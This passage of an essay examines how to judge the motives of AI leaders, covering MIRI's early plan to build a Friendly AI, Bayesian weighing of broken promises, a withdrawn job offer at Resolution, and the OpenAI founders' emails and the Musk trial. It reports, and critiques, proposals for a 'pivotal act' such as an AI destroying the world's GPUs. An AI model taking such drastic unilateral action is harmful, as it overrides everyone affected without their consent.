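MIRI's early plan to build a Friendly AI is a good test of these ideas because a small group of apparently sincere people proposed to take an enormous step on everyone's behalf. The best evidence of what they intended is an October 2013 conversation, whose transcript MIRI (2014) published. Karnofsky called the meeting because he, Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt often thought MIRI's strategy was bad but did not really know what it was.

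Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem by itself, "so our mission: just go do it." This meant finding people who could map the theoretical problems, raising money to pay them and holding workshops. He had never had much hope of making another project's AI safe by handing over results shortly before it destroyed the world. The builders would have to put safety first from the beginning. He said they did not have to work "in MIRI's basement", but they would need to be far more concerned about safety than any existing AI project was.

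Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave more varied reasons for concentrating on technical research. He thought it would help MIRI learn things about strategy that nobody could learn by speculation alone, attract more intelligent people and be better received by academics.

The visitors were sceptical. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should focus on building its own Friendly AI or on producing research that anyone could use. Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to be present from the start, and Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody fully understood how some of its parts worked. MIRI explained itself to these capable critics and published the result, although the critics had no power to stop it.

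Yudkowsky also said that a team that could reach a 90 per cent chance of success should put in the extra effort to reach 99.99999 per cent. He did not believe that statistical testing could achieve even 90 per cent. His stated standard was therefore very strict, and critics of the plan have to argue that MIRI could not have met it or would have wrongly believed that it had.

The argument about unilateral action was available at the time in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) that also recommended building institutions to make such situations rarer. Muehlhauser mentioned in the 2013 conversation that he was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

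### How the plan changed, and what to call it

MIRI's aims shifted several times. One participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* used an AI research tool to compile a timeline from MIRI's published documents, though the documents themselves are more reliable. At its founding, MIRI wanted to speed up the arrival of advanced AI because it assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky had abandoned that assumption by about 2003. Early in 2013, he and Muehlhauser agreed on a new mission statement, which said MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and build an advanced AI itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would not need to build one.

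The kind of AI MIRI had in mind also changed. At first it was what MIRI's researchers later called a sovereign, an AI that would act in the world on its own understanding of what humanity wants. At some point between 2014 and 2016 (participants' estimates differ), the aim became a more limited "task AI". Its operators would use it for one decisive action, or "pivotal act", to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. A standard example was destroying the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its research secret by default. By the end of 2020 it had said publicly that its newer line of research had largely failed, and in 2023 it made policy and communication its priorities.

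Dai originally described the 2013 plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world" to reduce the risk of extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and has spent many hours with MIRI's researchers, objected strongly. In his experience, they were trying to make technical progress, create a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. If someone was going to build a powerful AI anyway, he thought, advising them to use it to end the danger was hugely different from trying to take over the world. But he admitted he could not rule out that MIRI had also meant to build such an AI itself.

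Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, recalled internal discussions of pivotal acts. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told it had to be something much bigger. She thought it unclear how much of this MIRI expected to do itself. Taylor also found a 2013 sentence saying that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Dai replied that he had mainly meant the years before Habryka knew the organisation, and changed his wording to "world-altering".

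The new wording fits the evidence better. The documents show that Yudkowsky expected MIRI or a similar group to build an AI that would transform the world, and such an AI would have given its makers great power. "Take over the world" also suggests that they wanted that power, which these documents don't show.

### The case against the plan

Dai thinks MIRI's plan was bad, even if nobody in 2013 knew how hard alignment would be and it might have proved easy. He said much the same that year in his post *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, where he took what forecasters call the outside view, which means judging a project by how similar projects have turned out. Philosophers have fully solved almost none of their important problems. The designers of a Friendly AI would have to rely on many philosophical assumptions, and if the machine succeeded, some of those assumptions might govern the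 world permanently.

Yudkowsky answered that the solutions to these problems should fit on a page once people had cleared away their confusions. He did not count other philosophers' failures as evidence about his own chances, because they seemed to think completely differently from him. He said he would worry more if Gary Drescher failed, since Drescher, a writer, had independently reached the same view of free will. Dai replied that he feared Yudkowsky would reach wrong answers and believe they were right, not that MIRI would fail and waste its donors' money.

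The charge against Yudkowsky is overconfidence. He may have disregarded other philosophers because doing so flattered him, or because he had honestly compared their methods with his own. Either way, a reviewer would have needed to find out whether his solutions convinced competent people who had no stake in them.

Another participant in the 2013 discussion doubted that the philosophy was necessary. He thought people could build an AI that left humans in control and gave them time to work out the difficult questions later. Dai replied that people who took the time to stay in control would lose ground to others who used each new AI system immediately.

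The first of five arguments in Dai's 2025 post repeats his worry about untested philosophy, this time about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. A commenter asked what he would say to someone who considered academic philosophy too broken to defer to. The commenter then noted that being confident that nearly everyone else is wrong is different from being confident in one's own answer.

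Dai's second argument is that a small team could not have known whether it had found every hidden safety problem. A cautious team would never have launched its AI, which made the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would have been reckless. He draws a comparison with cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system is secure and discovered years later that a proof relied on a false assumption. Cryptographers check one another's work in public and gain credit for finding mistakes, but a secretive team would have had no such outside review. This argument would apply equally to a selfless team.

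Dai also objects that success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world, and that most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power had they known. The trust objection is about consent, so it would hold even if MIRI's staff had the best motives. Motives matter to the power objection, because the danger depends partly on what the group wants and how power changes it. But Dai makes no claim about what Yudkowsky or his colleagues wanted.

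Finally, Dai argues that MIRI's plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join a race, and predictably made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money. Another commenter asked him for examples of the plan hindering calls for a pause.

### Whether the plan did any harm

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied because he thought somebody should argue the other side. He described his comment as about 75 per cent his honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocacy, and noted that he had not been around at the time. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argues that Dai treats two decisions as one. In his view, Yudkowsky could have decided to try to build a Friendly AI without also deciding to tell people loudly how important and dangerous advanced AI would be, or the reverse.

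Byrnes doubts that MIRI's attempt to build advanced AI sped up the race. He guesses that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, expected MIRI to fail and did not see it as a competitor, especially as DeepMind took a very different technical approach. He thinks raising awareness probably did bring advanced AI closer, but also helped create the field of alignment. He has mixed feelings about raising awareness but leans in favour, because people whose lives are at risk should normally hear about the risk. He adds that Dai himself urged MIRI in 2004 to put more resources into highlighting the dangers.

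This distinction weakens Dai's fifth argument considerably. His evidence that MIRI influenced DeepMind is a talk and an introduction to an investor, neither of which required a plan to build anything. The distinction does not affect his other four arguments, which Byrnes answers differently. He believes somebody will eventually build a superhuman AI whatever anyone does. A large international project would also rely on doubtful philosophy, miss hidden problems, concentrate power and endanger people without their consent. If every available plan is very bad, the faults of one do not show that it was the wrong choice.

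Dai's preferred alternative was to increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people, by cloning or embryo selection, and to delay AI until they had grown up and could work on it. Byrnes objected that today's geniuses mostly don't work on AI safety and have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so adding more would probably speed up both. He is right that the comparison matters, because V in the model has to measure a step against what would happen without it. Even a reckless plan could have a positive value if disaster were otherwise certain. But the chance of disaster also has to be estimated, and the people most convinced that it is certain are the most likely to act on that belief.

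Other participants thought MIRI had shown it could be trusted to stop. Around 2011, Carl Shulman, a researcher close to MIRI, argued that one purpose of a small team was to be able to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Habryka thinks this prediction proved accurate, because MIRI may have tried in secret to build a safe AI, realised it would not work and changed course. He also points out that Yudkowsky wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence, and that he might switch if a better route appeared.

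Dai credits Yudkowsky with an unusual ability to change his mind, though he thinks the changes took too many years. He attributes the harmless outcome to luck and believes that if Yudkowsky's ideas had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world. MIRI's record can't settle whether Dai is right, because MIRI never had to refuse to launch a machine that appeared to work, which is much harder than abandoning research that isn't succeeding.

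The most demanding reply came from a commenter who argued that the plan would have been right if MIRI had really solved the problem. In the commenter's view, the team could have tried, launched the AI only if it had checked everything several times and worked out a "sane and moral process" for governing it, and otherwise built nothing. Dai asked whether anyone had ever written such a process down, and the commenter did not cite one. The commenter also thought that Dai's argument about checking proved too much, since experts do build systems that are probably secure. Dai said he would be less worried if thousands of first-rate researchers had examined the design for years, as they do with important encryption standards, but a fast and secret project could not have allowed that.

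The commenter thought that nobody should build a superhuman AI, but that if someone was going to do so anyway, it might be right for a group with a safe design to get there first. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. The commenter's view conflicts with that assumption, because it holds that a careful team's AI would be better than a careless team's. But a team's estimate of its own care is also uncertain. If several teams each plan to build first for the sake of safety, those that most overrate themselves are the most likely to go ahead. Dai rejected the commenter's rule for a similar reason, saying that people tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as evil and reckless. Here his criticism relies on self-serving bias as a general human tendency, so it doesn't depend on what any particular leader wanted.

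## What conduct can show about motives

Knowing that people tend to flatter themselves does little to help judge a particular leader. Critics cannot observe her motives, so they have to infer them from what she says and does. Most conduct is compatible with more than one motive, so they need to estimate how much more likely her conduct would be under one motive than under another.

### Weighing a broken promise

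Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

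Suppose an outsider's starting estimate, or prior, is a 20 per cent chance that the head of an AI laboratory is chiefly self-interested. She promised to let independent experts test every new model before release, but has now released one without the tests. The outsider thinks a self-interested leader would break such a promise 40 per cent of the time. He thinks a sincere leader would break it 20 per cent of the time, because she might change her mind about the value of the tests. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds that she is chiefly self-interested rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The probability rises from 20 to 33 per cent, which still leaves her more likely to be sincere than not.

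If a rival was about to release a similar model, many sincere leaders would have dropped the tests too. If the probability of dropping them is 60 per cent for an insincere leader and 50 per cent for a sincere one, the ratio is only 1.2 and the outsider's estimate rises to 23 per cent.

These probabilities are invented, and real critics can usually only make a rough guess. The division into two types is also crude, since most people have mixed motives and a leader who deceives herself may behave much like one who deceives others. But anyone who uses the formula has to ask how often sincere leaders behave the same way, a question that is easy to forget when the conduct is annoying.

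### Cheap words and costly acts

The same method shows why some kinds of conduct are better evidence than others. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and the outsider starts from 20 per cent in each case.

| Conduct | If sincere | If self-interested | Likelihood ratio | New estimate of self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a promise | 20% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| Breaks a promise under heavy pressure | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 23% |
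| Says she is worried about AI safety | 99% | 95% | 0.96 | 19% |
| Gives up a fortune to speak freely | 30% | 5% | 0.17 | 4% |

Leaders' professed concern for safety is very weak evidence of their motives, because nearly everyone who leads an alignment organisation professes it, whether out of sincere worry or to attract donors and staff.

A personal sacrifice is more informative about motives because a self-interested person would usually avoid it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he tried to give up millions of dollars to remain free to say what he believed. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later worked with him on a forecast of AI development, describes this in the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* as an incredibly strong sign of honesty. OpenAI later agreed to drop the restriction on its employees, but the evidence is no weaker if Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when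 he chose.

A financial sacrifice is weaker evidence about someone who mainly wants admiration, because people may admire her a great deal for making it. Alexander recalls wondering how he could say no to someone who had made such a sacrifice. That is no reason to suspect Kokotajlo, who could not have known how things would turn out. But critics should check whether an act required a leader to give up what they suspect her of wanting. If they suspect her of wanting power, they would learn more from her giving a board real authority to dismiss her than from her giving away her shares.

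### Several signs together

Critics usually cite more than one act. Four broken promises, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the outsider's estimate from 20 to 80 per cent. This is valid only if the four events are independent given the leader's motives. If all four promises depended on a donor who withdrew, any leader would have broken all of them or none. The last three then add no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 33 per cent. The same problem arises when several forum posts rely on the same former employee.

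People also notice broken promises more than kept ones. Suppose the leader made ten separate promises and broke three. The broken promises alone would raise the estimate to 67 per cent. But if self-interested leaders keep 60 per cent of their promises and sincere leaders keep 80 per cent, each kept promise multiplies the odds of self-interest by 0.75. The seven kept promises almost cancel out the three broken ones, and the estimate ends at 21 per cent. On average, a sincere leader would break two promises in ten and a self-interested one would break four, so breaking three is almost no evidence of either motive. To use a record fairly, critics need a full list of promises, preferably compiled by somebody who didn't know which ones the leader had broken.

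### How people misjudge motives

All this assumes that critics know roughly how sincere and self-interested people behave. Experiments suggest that people often overestimate how selfish others are.

Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, asked husbands and wives separately how responsible each of them was for various good and bad things in their marriage, and what they expected the other to say. Spouses tended to claim more than their share of both the credit and the blame, probably because people remember their own actions best. But they expected one another to claim too much of the credit and too little of the blame.

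People also overestimate how much others care about money. In *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (1999), Heath had business students predict how customer service staff at Citibank would rank eight features of a job. The students expected pay to come first, but the staff ranked it seventh and put developing their skills first. Heath also reports a survey of people preparing for the law school entrance test, in which 64 per cent said they had chosen law because it interested them. Only 12 per cent thought this was true of their peers, and 62 per cent thought their peers had chosen it for the money.

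Heath's comparisons rely on what people say about themselves, and people may understate their own interest in pay because it sounds bad. The true error is therefore probably smaller than the measured one, though people would have to understate their interest a great deal to move pay from first place to seventh.

Rivalry also distorts how people judge motives. *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants thought their own side took part in the conflict more from love of its members than from hatred of its opponents, and thought the reverse about the other side. In the last study, the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party's motives accurately, and the difference shrank. In the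 lawsuit experiments on self-serving bias, by contrast, plaintiffs and defendants still disagreed when they were offered a reward for accuracy.

None of these participants was judging the head of an AI company. Few people reach that position without wanting it, so these leaders may be unusually ambitious, and cynicism could be more accurate about them than about spouses or bank staff. Even so, the studies give critics a reason to distrust their first estimates, especially of a leader from a rival camp. Critics can check themselves by asking what they would have concluded if an ally had done the same thing. The leader's admirers are likely to err in her favour, so they should ask what they would have concluded if a rival had done it.

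### Whether to discuss intent at all

Some writers think motives should stay out of an argument altogether. In his 1940s essay *Bulverism*, C. S. Lewis invents Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man. Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because it is enough to assume the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly.

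Lewis objects that critics have to show that someone is wrong before they explain why. If a man claims to have a large bank balance, they should check his accounts. They should only ask whether wishful thinking misled him if the sums turn out to be wrong.

This is good advice when outsiders can check the evidence, but they can't when a chief executive is the only source for the results of a new AI model's safety tests. Her stake in those results is then a reason to give her word less weight, as with the laboratory director, but not to conclude that the model is dangerous.

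Alexander makes a more practical objection in his blog post *Caution on Bias Arguments* (2019). Accusations of bias are too easy to make, because almost any belief can be attributed to some bias. Critics of an AI company can say that its leader plays down the danger to protect the value of her shares. She can answer that they exaggerate it because their careers depend on people being afraid. Both may be partly right, but neither has addressed how dangerous the technology is.

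Nate Soares of MIRI argued that being able to expect good intentions from others is a public good, and that people in a community erode it when they attack one another's intentions. He accepted that this damage is sometimes necessary to stop someone who really does mean harm.

Ben Hoffman, a writer from the rationalist community, replied in *Bad Intent Is a Disposition, Not a Feeling* (2017) that bad intent lies in how a person is disposed to act, so someone can have it without feeling malice. An accusation of bad intent in this sense is easier to test than a claim about feelings. Colleagues can tell a leader that a statement of hers is misleading, then see whether she corrects it and whether she makes a similar one next month. A commenter on *What Just Happened* used a standard like this, blaming Karnofsky less for his long misjudgement of advanced AI than for making a very similar mistake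 straight afterwards.

Ngo also wants people to look at patterns of behaviour. In *What Just Happened* he uses "pessimization" for the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals, and says nobody with this tendency should have great power, whatever they intended. He thinks strong norms of charity and a fear of criticising powerful people kept the alignment community from establishing who was fooling themselves and who was lying. He asks readers to demand honest public conversations about what went wrong, and to let their impression of people's sincerity guide whom they fund and work for.

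A standard based on results avoids guessing at motives, but it needs a long record. Most leaders make only a few very large decisions, and one or two bad outcomes could be bad luck. Ngo's advice about sincerity also brings back the problem his standard was meant to avoid, because a skilled liar can sound sincere in a public conversation. He may well be right that charity protected some people who did not deserve it. But to show that the community was too charitable overall, he would also have to count the sincere people a harsher community would have wrongly condemned.

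Zack M. Davis, a writer on LessWrong, takes a darker view of people than Lewis does in *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), but his advice is similar. He thinks hidden motives are so common that it makes little sense to treat bad faith as a rare and shocking offence. Someone who expects hidden motives can stop worrying about whether other people are arguing in good faith and answer their arguments.

An argument is sound or unsound whoever makes it, so it can be judged without considering motives. But a funder or job applicant has to predict some of the leader's decisions that they will never see, so they need some view of what the leader wants.

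She does not have to publish it, though. When Ngo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he told colleagues that he had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. His colleagues learned that he no longer trusted the company enough to stay, but he did not accuse anyone of a bad motive.

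### Yudkowsky's claim to have known early

Judgements of character would be most useful before a person has gained much power. In 2026, Yudkowsky claimed they were easy to make. Dai had asked how effective altruists differed from rationalists, and Yudkowsky took him to be suggesting that people decided who belonged to which group only in hindsight. He replied that, as he remembered it, "it is really really not hard to tell, in advance, early on."

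Yudkowsky's example concerns a man he expected to cause trouble, so it goes further than telling two groups apart. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for FTX's philanthropic arm and then for OpenAI, and later founded a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. Yudkowsky recalls that at their first meeting, Aschenbrenner asked him why he did not move his forecast of advanced AI closer to those of all the intelligent people who expected it later. Yudkowsky answered that he did not consider those people his equals in judging the question. He remembers that Aschenbrenner gave him a look of utter contempt and walked away without another word.

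In 2026, the hedge fund got into serious difficulty. Citing the *Financial Times*, Varma writes in *Trading 000* that its lenders demanded more security for their loans, and that Citadel, a much larger investment firm, negotiated to buy about 16 billion dollars of its shares at a discount of more than 10 per cent. By then it was easy to see an old look of contempt as significant.

Yudkowsky says he "rather expected" trouble from then on, but he admits that he said nothing against Aschenbrenner at the time, so the early part of his judgement rests on his memory alone. He classed Aschenbrenner as actively harmful only later, when Aschenbrenner was at FTX's philanthropic arm and, in Yudkowsky's opinion, began to oppose every good idea. Yudkowsky also says that he does not usually consider himself good at reading faces.

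Memory is unreliable in such cases. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Yudkowsky could likewise be honest and still misremember a vague dislike as a prediction.

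It is also unclear what he got right. Someone replying to Yudkowsky disputed his remark that effective altruists had "picked" Aschenbrenner to run their hedge fund, guessing that Aschenbrenner had wanted to start it himself and that most of the money came from elsewhere. This person thought the fund was still up about 80 per cent for the year. Another participant said that, judging by public data, it appeared to have lost nearly everything not invested in Anthropic. If so, Aschenbrenner took too much risk with borrowed money, which is a failure of judgement and has little to do with contempt for a dissenter.

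Even someone skilled at reading people would raise many false alarms if few people are dangerous. Imagine that 50 out of 1,000 newcomers to the field are unfit for power. A very perceptive observer spots 40 of them but also wrongly suspects one in five of the other 950. Of the 230 people she suspects, only 40, or 17 per cent, are unfit. Years later she will probably remember the suspects who became notorious.

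One participant described a similar look of contempt from another prominent researcher and wished they had spoken publicly about it sooner. If everyone publicly reported such looks, the 190 innocent people would suffer along with the 40. Yudkowsky could test his claim with much less harm by writing down dated predictions about particular people, leaving them with someone he trusts, and later counting both the hits and the misses.

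### Resolution's withdrawn offer

Ngo's judgement of Resolution is better documented, because he published his account within weeks. Resolution, formerly called Sequent, wants to use AI to automate much of alignment research. Its founders came mostly from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group. At its launch, Resolution aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

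By Ngo's account, he had already signed the offer when he told Jesse Hoogland, a founder, about a political reading course he had designed. He wanted to run it again before he started work, so that nobody would think it was part of his job at Resolution. He says its topics include racial differences in IQ, the feminisation of universities and what he calls anti-white racism, as well as material that is not right-wing at all. Hoogland and another founder, Daniel Murfet, then withdrew the offer.

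Ngo learned the reasons in later conversations. Irving, also a founder, was more concerned about Ngo's posts on Twitter than about the course. Irving hoped to recruit academics new to alignment and worried that they might not join if they heard about the posts, though Ngo did not get the impression that any particular candidate had said so. Irving also claimed that he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts.

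Ngo concluded that he could not recommend working at Resolution. Its research could advance AI capabilities as well as safety, and he thinks people who make decisions like this one seldom have the virtues needed to handle such work responsibly.

The episode was more complicated than a broken promise. After learning that the founders were concerned, but before they withdrew the offer, Ngo wrote that he would not hold them to any commitments if they wanted to reconsider. He admits that he should have mentioned the course before accepting. He also gives Resolution credit for making the offer at all, since its leaders already had some idea that he was controversial.

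Readers of his account proposed several motives. One thought the founders wanted to exclude a political opponent and were using other people's possible reactions as a pretext. Another replied that the founders would then have been unlikely to make the offer, because people notice their own objections to a candidate before they think of other people's. The first answered that the founders had not yet seen the course when they made the offer. Someone else suggested that the founders could have believed Ngo would do excellent work and treat everyone well, and still have expected to lose more good researchers than they gained. One commenter who was sometimes put off by Ngo's politics agreed with him about Resolution, arguing that original alignment research will lead people to uncomfortable ideas.

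Money could also have played a part. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of the $160 million depends on a combination of successful hiring and the need for computing power. If the founders already expected those terms, they had a financial reason to avoid anyone who might put recruits off. But founders who cared only about preventing a catastrophe, and who thought a large team would help, would also have wanted to hire quickly. Avoiding people who might deter recruits is therefore about equally likely under either motive, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

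The grant announcement does not mention Ngo, and Hoogland, Murfet and Irving do not seem to have published their own account of the decision. The public therefore knows their reasons only from Ngo, whom they turned down. He has an obvious stake, although he reports several facts in their favour.

He also says that the weight he gives to the episode is strongly influenced by his existing view that the alignment community keeps failing to achieve its goals. If a withdrawn offer is twice as likely from leaders who give in to pressure as from leaders who stand firm, someone who saw a 50 per cent chance that Resolution's leaders would give in should now put it at 67 per cent. Someone who began at 20 per cent should now put it at 33 per cent. These two people can agree about what happened and still reasonably disagree about whether to work there.

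There is now a little evidence about what came next. Ngo had expected to do agent foundations research at Resolution, which has since hired other people for that work. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the new hires write that joining is not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else Resolution does. They expect to disagree with some of its research priorities, and Resolution plans to publish some of their discussions. One of Ngo's fears was that Resolution would do automation research that might improve general-purpose AI, and the new hires' best guess is that it will avoid such research.

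This counts slightly against his prediction that Resolution would be a restrictive place to think. But disagreements about research priorities are much less likely to scare off recruits than disagreements about race, and new employees have reasons to be hopeful about their employer. Irving's claim about left-wing posts is a better test. If Resolution knowingly hires someone whose left-wing posts are just as likely to put recruits off, his explanation will be much harder to believe.

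## What scrutiny of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders has found

Resolution's founders have kept their messages private, so outsiders can only guess why they withdrew Ngo's offer. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in 2024, made years of its founders' emails and notes public. There is less material on Anthropic, mostly promises and published policies, but critics have compared it closely with what the company did.

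### The founders question one another

In July 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with 55 staff. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, thought that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might cost up to $10 billion. The founders decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise that much, and spent the next weeks negotiating over who would control it. According to OpenAI (2024), which published some of the founders' messages, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, reported that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent.

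On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. They wrote that they had kept quiet until then because they feared losing both men as partners.

Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he did not want to control the finished AGI. They answered that his behaviour in the negotiation suggested that he did. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep absolute control later, whatever he intended at the time.

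They told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for the quantity a system is designed to minimise. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed during the talks. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals.

Finally, they admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of who would control AGI because their shares seemed good enough.

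This admission is the best evidence from either company that self-interest affected an important decision. Sutskever and Brockman made it at the time, it embarrassed them, and it explains how their judgement was distorted. They left the most important question alone because the deal suited them, which didn't require them to believe anything false, and they realised this only when they were about to commit themselves. They may have exaggerated their own faults to soften their criticism of the other two, but it would be odd to invent faults of this kind.

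Their argument against Musk's terms depended much less on what he wanted. They wrote that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could create one in which he couldn't. That objection would have applied even to someone with good motives. Their questions to Altman, by contrast, were about motive, and he did not answer them in the published exchange. Musk replied the same afternoon that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

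Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* presents the email as evidence that the two men had serious concerns about Altman as early as 2017. They did, but they also credited him with giving deep and correct answers whenever they were stuck, and with standing up to Musk over the control of AGI when they had not. Quoting only their doubts about Altman would misrepresent the email.

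### What Brockman wrote in his journal

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In his lawsuit he accused Altman and Brockman of taking his donations for a charity and turning the charity into a business. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from it in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial.

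Fortune (2026) calls Brockman's journal the most damaging piece of evidence for Musk's fraud claim. In an entry that Fortune dates to September 2017, Brockman wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. In November he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they set up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie."

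OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives longer extracts, one of which changes the meaning of a quotation. Musk's lawyers had written that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the full notes of the call, he was discussing how to move from a non-profit to a philanthropic kind of company, and he said he would start on the details the next day.

The longer extracts help Brockman less. OpenAI says that in the autumn of 2017 Musk wanted him and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit by giving Musk two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time. They refused, and OpenAI says that in the line about a lie, Brockman was declining to make a promise he might not keep. But Fortune places the line after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. If Fortune is right, Brockman was worrying about a promise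 he had already made.

In the same entry, Brockman expected a nasty fight if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit. He predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him, which is hard to explain as a scruple. OpenAI replies that their preference was no secret, because they had shared it with Musk and his staff. That answers the charge that they hid their wish for a for-profit, but it doesn't fully address whether they hid their wish for one without Musk, which Brockman seems to have thought was the dishonest part.

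He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI created its for-profit arm without Musk, but only after he had resigned. OpenAI says Musk supported its attempt to raise billions as he left, and doubted only that it could raise the money.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed Brockman to admit that amassing a $30 billion fortune was far outside OpenAI's mission, Local News Matters reports. The size of the fortune proves little about what Brockman wanted in 2017, when nobody knew what the shares would be worth. The question in his journal about a billion dollars is better evidence, and it is consistent with what he and Sutskever told the other founders that September. Together they show that money was one of Brockman's motives, but not that it was the main one, because people don't write about things in their journals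 in proportion to how much they care about them.

### A verdict about dates

Musk wanted the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the verdict. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. To grant these remedies, the court would have had to decide what the founders had promised and whether they had broken those promises to enrich themselves.

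The court did not rule on the merits of Musk's claims against OpenAI. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but on 18 May 2026 the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the deadlines as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had happened before those dates.

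The case ended before jurors could consider the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains, so it neither cleared Altman and Brockman of deceiving Musk nor found that they had. Both sides still claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, said the jurors had seen the lawsuit as contrived after the fact. Musk said the only question had been when the defendants stole the charity, and that he would appeal.

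Much of the testimony was about character. When Molo asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His answer is weak evidence of dishonesty, because the head of a company this large, with this many enemies, would probably have been called a liar whether or not he was one.

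OpenAI also asked the public to judge Musk's motives, calling the lawsuit harassment intended to help xAI. Musk stood to gain from damaging a competitor. He had also registered a company in September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new structure, so he can't have thought a for-profit was in itself a betrayal. But his motives don't change what Brockman wrote. After Altman's first day on the witness stand, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that no head of an AI company could easily present himself as morally superior.

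Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Altman for a lack of candour, read new reporting on Altman's break with Musk and found Altman's account more accurate than Musk's (*OpenAI #16*, written as thezvi). Because Mowshowitz is a critic of Altman, his judgement is stronger evidence than either man's own statement.

### The board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's board had questioned Altman's character long before the trial. In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, sent secret memos to three other directors, and they discussed whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

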